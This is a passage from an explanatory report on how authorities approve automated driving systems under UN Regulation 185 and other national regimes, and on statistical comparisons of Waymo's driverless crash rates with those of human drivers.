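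Checking the accuracy of a manufacturer's results takes fewer tests than checking the system's safety, but it can still take many. Suppose a manufacturer submits 10,000 results and the assessor repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If 10% of the results are false, the assessor is almost certain to find at least one. If 1% are false, the chance is 39%. The same 50 tests reveal little about rare faults, since an ADS that fails in one scenario out of 1,000 would pass all of them 95% of the time.

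Under a further proposal recorded by UNECE, if a car fails a confirmatory test, the assessor would give the results to the manufacturer, which would repeat the test. If the car fails again, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and supply evidence that it works. If the two results differ, the parties would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This protects the manufacturer if the assessor sets up the test incorrectly, for example by misplacing a pedestrian dummy. However, the proposal doesn't set a number of failures at which the authority should refuse the system. As with any retest, the assessor should at least draw new scenarios after each repair.

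Manufacturers may have to apply for approval before the final guidance exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the earliest session that could adopt it, at least a month after Regulation 185 is due to enter into force. Until the guidance is adopted, much will depend on the authority's judgement.

### Grounds for refusal

An authority has straightforward grounds to refuse an application if the manufacturer has no working safety management system, the car cannot store the required data, or the ADS breaks traffic law in a test. Before granting approval, the authority must also be satisfied, under the 1958 treaty, that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep production in line with the approved design.

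Refusing a system for an unconvincing safety case is harder because the rules set no maximum crash rate. The authority has to identify the weak step in the argument and defend its judgement if the manufacturer disagrees. In the crossing example, it could refuse because the policy and the monitor share a perception system and the developer has no evidence that the two fail independently. That refusal would be well founded, but another authority might accept the developer's explanation.

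The text of Regulation 185 makes some of these disputes more likely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. If an authority refuses a car over a requirement that has no specific assessment provision, the manufacturer can reasonably ask what evidence would have been enough.

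Definitions can affect refusals too. Before the vote, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. Others noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts left the definition for later discussion.

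Mutual recognition makes each authority's judgement matter more, because one approval can put a car on roads in many countries. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's rules on the competence of authorities also applied to those that receive approvals from abroad. Britain's delegate answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A country may therefore have to rely on experts it did not choose. If three authorities each had a 10% chance of approving a case they should refuse, and judged it independently, a manufacturer that could apply to all three would have about a 27% chance of at least one approval. Authorities can reduce this risk by telling each other why they refused an application.

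If the ADS were approved separately from the car, a single judgement would cover even more vehicles. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined this option, which could spare a supplier from repeating the whole assessment for every carmaker that buys its system. They also found difficulties, including unclear legal responsibility and suppliers and carmakers withholding information from each other. Safety can also change with the car, for instance if its brakes are weaker than assumed in the monitor's design. The British paper therefore proposes validating the system in vehicles, even where several vehicles share one management audit.

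### Documents or fixed tests

Industry supports the emphasis on documents. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the rules for favouring no particular technology or use. CLEPA represents automotive suppliers, whose experts helped write the rules and who hope to sell the systems, but its argument has merit. A fixed set of tests for motorway lane-keeping would be of little use for judging a robotaxi, and one written for robotaxis might depend on a sensor that the next design does not use.

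Documents can cover more than any test programme. An authority could not stage enough crashes to establish a death rate, but it can read about the developer's simulations, near-misses and hazard analysis. An earlier EU rule on automated vehicles requires documentation from the manufacturer because, according to its recitals (published on EUR-Lex), the complexity of these systems makes it necessary to supplement performance tests.

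The case for fixed tests is that they produce the same verdict whoever runs them, and that a manufacturer cannot pass them by writing well. They are also less work for the authority. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a British study of low-speed automated vehicles, warns that a regulator may find full safety cases impractical to scrutinise and proposes giving it a shorter report. Chen and colleagues' method for end-to-end driving would produce at least 150 smaller cases. An assessor who spent two days on each would need 300 working days, and the developer would have released several new versions by then. But the people who want the approval would write the shorter report, and they may leave out the doubts that an assessor most needs to read.

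Fixed tests are better grounds for refusing a system than for approving one. Suppose half of the systems submitted for approval are safe, and 99% of the safe ones pass a set of fixed tests, but 60% of the unsafe ones also pass because their developers trained them for the tests. A pass then raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to only 62%, while a failure lowers it to 2%. An authority could therefore refuse any system that fails a fixed test, regardless of its documentation, and still require a convincing safety case from the developers of those that pass. This would restore some of the certainty lost under the UN rules, but it would require agreeing on the tests and updating them.

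The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Four procedures compared

China combines the two approaches. In June 2026 its industry ministry said the national standard would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). It would also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. The government approved the mandatory standard the following month. From 1 July 2027 the standard will require track tests, road tests and third-party tests, in addition to the uniform scenarios described earlier.

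The European Union already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. Its suggested limit on deaths is not compulsory. Member states' authorities assess vehicles using tests and the manufacturer's documents, and the manufacturer must have a safety management system. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. An unofficial guide, kvynlim's *EU ADS Type Approval*, describes additional provisions for automated valet parking, including a definition of the smallest relevant object. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU will probably also bring UN Regulation 185 into its approval system.

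In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and lawfully. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and if nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances. This offence addresses the kind of conduct for which regulators punished Cruise, although prosecutors would still have to discover the omission.

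The United States has no federal approval for automated driving. The federal safety standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, and the states decide on testing, deployment and insurance, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains. A proposed voluntary programme called AV STEP would have let NHTSA review developers' safety evidence, but the government withdrew it in June 2026. NHTSA has proposed adapting its standards for gear selection and brakes to automated vehicles, but neither would measure how well an ADS drives. The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

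| | Who decides before deployment | Main evidence | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The government, under a mandatory standard from July 2027 | Track, road and third-party tests, with uniform scenarios | A laboratory could repeat the published track scenarios with a production car |
| European Union | A member state's approval authority | Prescribed tests and the manufacturer's documents | The legal requirements and any repeatable tests, but not the confidential file |
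| Britain | Ministers, who authorise the vehicle | Evidence that it drives safely and lawfully, judged against published principles | Whether ministers' yearly reports support their claims about safety |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and states control its operation | The manufacturer's own evidence, with federal tests and investigations after sale | Crash reports and recalls, but no federal approval file |

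China's procedure gives outsiders the most tests they can repeat before the cars have driven far. A laboratory could buy a car and run the same cut-in test, but it could not easily check the result of a public-road test because the traffic is different each time. The American procedure gives outsiders more evidence after deployment, but they can't learn from it beforehand why the manufacturer considered the car safe.

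### Re-approving a retrained network

Type approval suits products that don't change after the authority examines them. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* argues that periodic certification can't keep up with systems whose behaviour changes with software updates. If a developer releases a new driving policy every six weeks and each approval takes twelve, its cars will always run software at least two releases old, and known faults will stay on the road while their fixes await approval.

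UN procedure therefore lets an authority extend an existing approval instead of repeating the whole process. For a retrained network, the main steps are:

1. The manufacturer works out whether the new software affects anything covered by the approval.
2. If it does, the manufacturer informs the authority and supplies evidence about the change.
3. The authority extends the approval, asks for more tests or requires a new approval.
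4. The manufacturer installs the new version and records which vehicles have received it.

UN Regulation 156 governs how manufacturers manage software updates. The manufacturer must first decide whether an update affects any driving requirement. This is much easier for ordinary software, where the manufacturer can tell that changing the braking limit affects braking and changing a map colour does not. Retraining an end-to-end policy may slightly change its response to every scene, so the manufacturer can't easily show that any driving requirement is unaffected.

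According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amended version of Regulation 156 requires a software identifier for updates made after a car is registered. This should help an outsider find out which approved software a car uses. But in the regulation's original version, the identifier had to change only when an update led to a new or extended approval. Under that rule, two cars could have different network weights and the same identifier. A digital fingerprint of the weights would distinguish the cars without revealing how the network works.

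The same guidance tells authorities to avoid repeating tests where possible. This makes sense when a developer changes a camera bracket and leaves the policy alone, but when the network changes, the old one's pass is weaker evidence about the new one. Small changes can also add up. Suppose an authority requires new tests only when a release changes more than 1% of the policy's decisions on a fixed set of recordings. After ten releases that each change just under 1%, nearly 10% of the decisions may differ from those of the tested version. The authority could prevent this by comparing each release with the last version it tested, rather than with the previous release. A list of later work reported by GlobalAutoRegs includes "system updates and thresholds", so governments still have to decide how much change is too much.

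The Netherlands has proposed a different solution, an AI management system. The authority would examine how a company collects data, trains and validates its networks, controls changes and monitors the networks in use. According to the Dutch presentation, this would avoid the need for test procedures specific to each AI product and for re-approving model updates. Developers could correct faults quickly, and an audit of the whole process might catch problems that tests of one version would miss. But a well-run process can still produce a bad network. If one in fifty releases from such a process contained a serious fault, a developer with nine releases a year would have a 17% chance of putting at least one serious fault on the road each year. A short set of tests on every release would give the authority some protection, even without a full re-approval.

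### End-to-end systems on the December agenda

The UN group that maintains the rules will hold the first meeting of its second phase in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the agenda includes end-to-end systems as a separate subject, along with hazards that arise without any malfunction, the assessment of the competent and careful driver, and mismatches between requirements and how they are assessed.

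In October, Japan prepared a paper for the discussion. It credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and costing less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that outsiders can see little of how the systems decide, that their behaviour may be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan wants the group to identify the issues first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. The December meeting is therefore more likely to produce a list of problems than a new rule.

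A confirmatory test may not give the same result every time. If small differences in timing or lighting make a policy fail a scenario in one run out of ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run. Twenty runs would reduce the chance of missing the fault to 12%. The rules could require repeated tests for every ADS without mentioning neural networks, so they would remain neutral between technologies.

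After a crash involving a system with separate modules, investigators may discover that the perception module missed a cyclist, and engineers can correct the detector. With an end-to-end policy, they may find no such explanation. The authority could instead require the manufacturer to recreate the crash, vary it in hundreds of ways and show that the retrained policy avoids it. This would test the repair without explaining the original failure, so related faults might remain in situations that nobody thought to test.

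### Reports from the road

Under the UN rules, approval requires the manufacturer to continue monitoring its cars' performance, report significant safety events to the authority and keep the recorded data available for oversight. These duties could reveal faults that no test covered, but only if the rules define the right events to report.

The reporting rules have a gap for cars that stop in dangerous places. The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" (MRC) for the state, usually a stop, that an ADS must reach when it cannot safely continue. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach this state. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out that the text does not require a report under this heading if the car reaches the state in an unsafe location, or if a conflict occurs on the way there. A car that stops on a level crossing and leaves before a train arrives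 could therefore count as a success. Britain has since raised reporting after such stops as an open question for the group.

The European Commission distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near-misses and risky behaviour. Data on leading indicators accumulate faster, so an authority could notice a bad release before anyone is hurt. But leading indicators are also easier to define in the manufacturer's favour. If only gaps below half a metre count as near-misses, the record will not show that a driving policy often passes cyclists at 60 centimetres.

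The Commission has also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, an update could make every car in a city stop at green lights. The plan would need to specify who can withdraw the update, how quickly the cars can return to the old version, and how to move any that block an ambulance. An authority could test the plan with a drill before approving the service.

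For outsiders to calculate a crash rate from any of these reports, the authority would have to publish them together with the distance driven.

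## Measuring driverless fleets against human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Finding a comparable human crash rate is harder than calculating Waymo's, because reasonable methods can give human rates that differ several-fold.

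### Making the two counts comparable

The human crashes should come from the same kinds of road, places and years as the fleet's. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways until recently, so researchers remove freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Location matters within a city too. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be 4.8. If the fleet's own rate is 3, it looks 7% worse than people when compared with 2.8 and 38% better when compared with 4.8.

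American drivers also fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries, according to a federal estimate. Companies have much less choice, because since 2021 a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, has required them to report crashes in which automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. It now has damage thresholds closer to those for police reports.

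Researchers can correct for this difference in two ways. They can raise the human count to include unreported crashes, which means dividing the reported number of injury crashes by 0.68 if 32% go unreported. Or they can count only the crashes in the companies' reports that an ordinary driver would have reported.

The remaining choice is how severe a crash must be to count. Crashes that cause serious injuries matter most and rarely go unrecorded, but there are few of them. Minor crashes are much more common, though the recorded number depends on who reports them. Airbag deployment is a useful middle level because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report the crash.

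Tow-aways are a less objective measure of severity, because operators collect any automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Automated cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes when Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, but no reversing crashes were left when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

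### The insurance institute's study

The most useful outside check comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. IIHS funded the study, which has been submitted to a journal but is still a preprint.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all operators. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because they were not crashes, took place off public roads, or involved a car that a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, which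 together make up 22% of the 736. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
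| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%), based on 14 Waymo crashes. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

Los Angeles accounts for a larger share of the human miles than of Waymo's. Weighting each area by Waymo's mileage instead changes the two reductions only slightly, to 67% and 80%.

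The result depends more on how the researchers read the crash descriptions. Counting only the definite cases would leave 25 crashes and a reduction of 88%. The researchers checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. But the same percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human one. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had judged 55% of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes reportable, instead of 17%.

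The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller reduction there might reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash. The choice of area may matter as much, because the human figures cover the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city, where crashes are more frequent.

Empty cars lower a driverless fleet's injury rate without making its driving safer. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had nobody inside to be hurt. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. If the empty-car crashes had ended in injury or an unrecorded outcome as often as those with passengers did, Waymo's rate of such crashes would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Jang found a larger effect on a different measure, the share of crashes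 in which someone was hurt. That share was 28% for the driverless crashes he examined and 66% for human ones, and empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

### Waymo's own figures and the insurance claims

On its website, Waymo applies its published method to a newer and much larger driving record. Its human benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the rates and reductions Waymo reports.

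| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Waymo crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 80 | −82% |

Waymo's figures are also 93% lower for crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The cyclist result adds new evidence, because the IIHS sample contained only three cyclist crashes, too few to show a difference in either direction.

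The airbag result is Waymo's best answer to the objection about empty cars, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The objection about unreported crashes matters more. Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for unreported crashes, and without that correction the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The two studies' injury results, 81% and 82%, agree less closely than they appear to. Waymo reports rates about two and a half times those of IIHS for both its own cars and human drivers, so the differences nearly cancel. They don't cancel in San Francisco, where IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to only 1.87, and most of the remaining gap presumably comes from where the driving takes place. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below its own benchmark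 but would be only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for a fleet that works in the city, but it depends more on modelling. Outsiders can check that modelling because Waymo publishes the mileage and human crash counts for each small area. The mileage itself comes from the company, but Waymo would have to be overstating it about five-fold to hide an injury rate as high as the human one.

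Waymo has conducted and published two peer-reviewed comparisons of this kind. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead, meaning claims that other people make against a driver's insurance. Its peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims than with human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims data doesn't depend on what people tell the police, and an insurer has its own reasons to count claims carefully. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo, and some of the same researchers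 wrote Waymo's crash studies. Waymo's website still describes the later study as under review. Of the three sources, only IIHS worked separately from Waymo, though it too needed the company's mileage data.

### What the record shows about deaths

The federal data contain no fatal crash involving any company's ADS from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 at the human rate. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

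At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance the fleet has now driven. By the same test used for crash-free miles, the fleet could claim a lower fatal crash rate with 95% confidence if it had been involved in no more than one. Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. If all three crashes in that combined category had been fatal, a fleet with the human rate would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The fleet's record also combines miles driven by many software versions.

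### Operators without published mileage

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Tesla, Zoox or any operator other than Waymo because it did not have their mileage. Ten reportable crashes would be a poor record over one million miles, more than twice the human rate in the IIHS study, but a good record over ten million. Tesla's years of driver-assistance data can't substitute for driverless mileage, because a person was supervising the car. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, the IIHS results apply only to Waymo, so they are not evidence that Tesla's cars are either safe or dangerous.

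Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their number, so he did not need mileage data. He used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in police data, then compared the 2021–2024 crashes with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

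This method can identify what is unusual about an operator's crashes, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. A company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo and ten times as many per mile. The method also provides little information about Tesla so far, because the comparison ends before Tesla's robotaxi service began. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under the wider of Jang's two definitions and all but one under the narrower.

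Regulators could require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Waymo, Cruise and human Uber drivers in San Francisco because California's regulators had collected their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want crash reports to state who or what was driving at the moment of impact and to describe damage in standard terms. Three researchers can get these details by reading several hundred crash descriptions, but that will not work for fleets many times larger.

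### Comparisons with better drivers

All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The strictest measured alternative is in Swiss Re's later study, which also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that this group represents cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars.

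This benchmark is only a little stricter than the first one. If Waymo's injury claims were 8% of the general rate and 10% of the newer cars' rate, the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general. They had about 14% fewer property damage claims. People who drive newer cars may differ from other drivers in age or income, and some of them drive drunk.

Nobody can measure the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, and Waymo can't derive it from its NIEON model. But if impaired drivers drive 5% of the miles, they would have to cause 82% of all injury crashes to bring everyone else's injury crash rate down to Waymo's, which is 19% of the average. At the cautious end of the IIHS interval, the share would be 70%. Both shares seem implausibly high, so the fleet probably has fewer injury crashes per mile than sober, attentive drivers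 do on average. The best drivers may still be far better than the average for that group.

### How many drivers the fleet beats

To turn an average into a ranking, we have to assume how risk varies between drivers. Let x be a driver's crash rate divided by the average for all drivers. If x follows an exponential distribution, many drivers have very low rates and a few have very high ones. The share of drivers with a rate above x is then

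e^(−x)

A fleet 81% below the average has x = 0.19 and beats e^(−0.19), or about 83% of drivers. In a gamma distribution of shape 2, drivers differ less, and the share with a rate above x is

e^(−2x) × (1 + 2x)

The same fleet then beats about 94% of them. The table also includes a distribution in which drivers differ more. The ranges come from the IIHS confidence interval for injury crashes.

| Assumed distribution of risk | Share of drivers beaten | Range | Reduction needed to enter the safest tenth |
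|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 0.5 (widest) | 66% | 57–74% | 98% |
| Exponential | 83% | 73–90% | 89% |
| Gamma, shape 2 (narrowest) | 94% | 86–98% | 73% |

The same crash record can therefore put the fleet well inside the safest tenth or well outside it, depending on the spread among human drivers. The narrower the spread, the closer the best drivers are to the average, and the easier it is to beat nearly everyone. More driverless miles would narrow the ranges but wouldn't help us choose between the rows.

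Crash records for individual drivers would help show how widely crash rates vary. If those rates follow a gamma distribution with shape k and a mean of μ crashes per driver, the variance of the crash counts is μ + μ²/k. For drivers who average 0.52 crashes in twenty years, the variance is 0.66 with shape 2, 0.79 with the exponential (shape 1) and 1.06 with the widest distribution (shape 0.5). A couple of thousand complete records could distinguish shape 2 from the exponential if everyone had driven the same distance on similar streets. Because real drivers differ in both, researchers would also need each person's mileage by type of road, for instance from insurers that track driving with a phone or a device in the car, and how often the person drove drunk or tired. It would be simpler to start with a study of claims among professional drivers who work the same streets as the robotaxis, though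 this would compare the robotaxis with one good group of drivers rather than with the best individuals.

### Involvement is not fault

A crash count includes crashes that a car didn't cause, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. As a rough comparison, if each human crash has one main contributor, however many vehicles are involved, human drivers would be the main contributor in about 2.2 crashes per million miles and be involved in another 1.8 that somebody else caused. On this assumption, Waymo's cars are the main contributor in 91% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and are involved in 41% fewer crashes that somebody else caused.

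Even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit by others, so the distributions above can't be right to give some drivers a crash risk close to zero. If other people's mistakes kept even the best driver's injury crash rate above 20% of the average, a fleet at 19% would rank above every human driver. Ranking by crashes caused would be a better test of skill, but someone would have to judge the cause of every crash, for both the fleet and the human drivers.

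Those judgements rest largely on accounts that the operators wrote. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, which was given only the operator's description, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 7 of them. Human readers may be less influenced by the operator's framing, but IIHS researchers had no independent account of most crashes either.

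An automated car can also help cause crashes that look like someone else's fault. In Jang's data, the automated car was standing still in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Some of those cars were surely waiting in traffic, but others may have stopped where no driver would expect it. Jang did not find the same pattern in rear-end crashes, which is some evidence against the idea that abrupt stops explain why automated cars are so rarely the ones that strike from behind. The IIHS figures are also evidence against it, since other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance.

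Liability claims reflect fault better than crash counts do, because someone has to argue that the insured car was responsible. But some claims are weak, and companies settle some of those. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes, which it calls a legal question.

### Dangers that crash rates miss

Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026 concerned faults in how the vehicles handled school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Any of these faults could lead to a serious injury before it showed up in a crash rate.

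American drivers must usually stop when a school bus is letting children off. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 stopped buses, and a child is in the way on one pass in a thousand. The expected number of injured children is 0.1, so these 100 violations will probably add nothing to the crash record. A better measure is the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses encountered. Cameras on the buses could count these for both robotaxis and human drivers without using any company's data.

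Flooded roads are rare, but cars in a fleet share the same software, so a fleet may drive tens of millions of dry miles and then send several cars into the same flooded underpass on one night. The risk looks tiny when averaged over all those miles, even though it is high for everyone riding that night. A regulator would have to assess the hours driven in wet conditions separately and test the fault in simulation or on a track.

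The published comparisons cover only surface streets, so they exclude construction zones on freeways. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore no evidence about how its cars, traveling at 65 miles per hour, respond to a lane closed by cones.

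Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to be consistent with police data, which omit vehicles that weren't touched. But this means that if a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi.

Robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews. If one blocks a fire engine for three minutes, someone in a burning building half a mile away may be harmed without any collision. Such a delay doesn't belong in a crash report, so fire and ambulance services would have to record it themselves, with the time lost and the operator's name.
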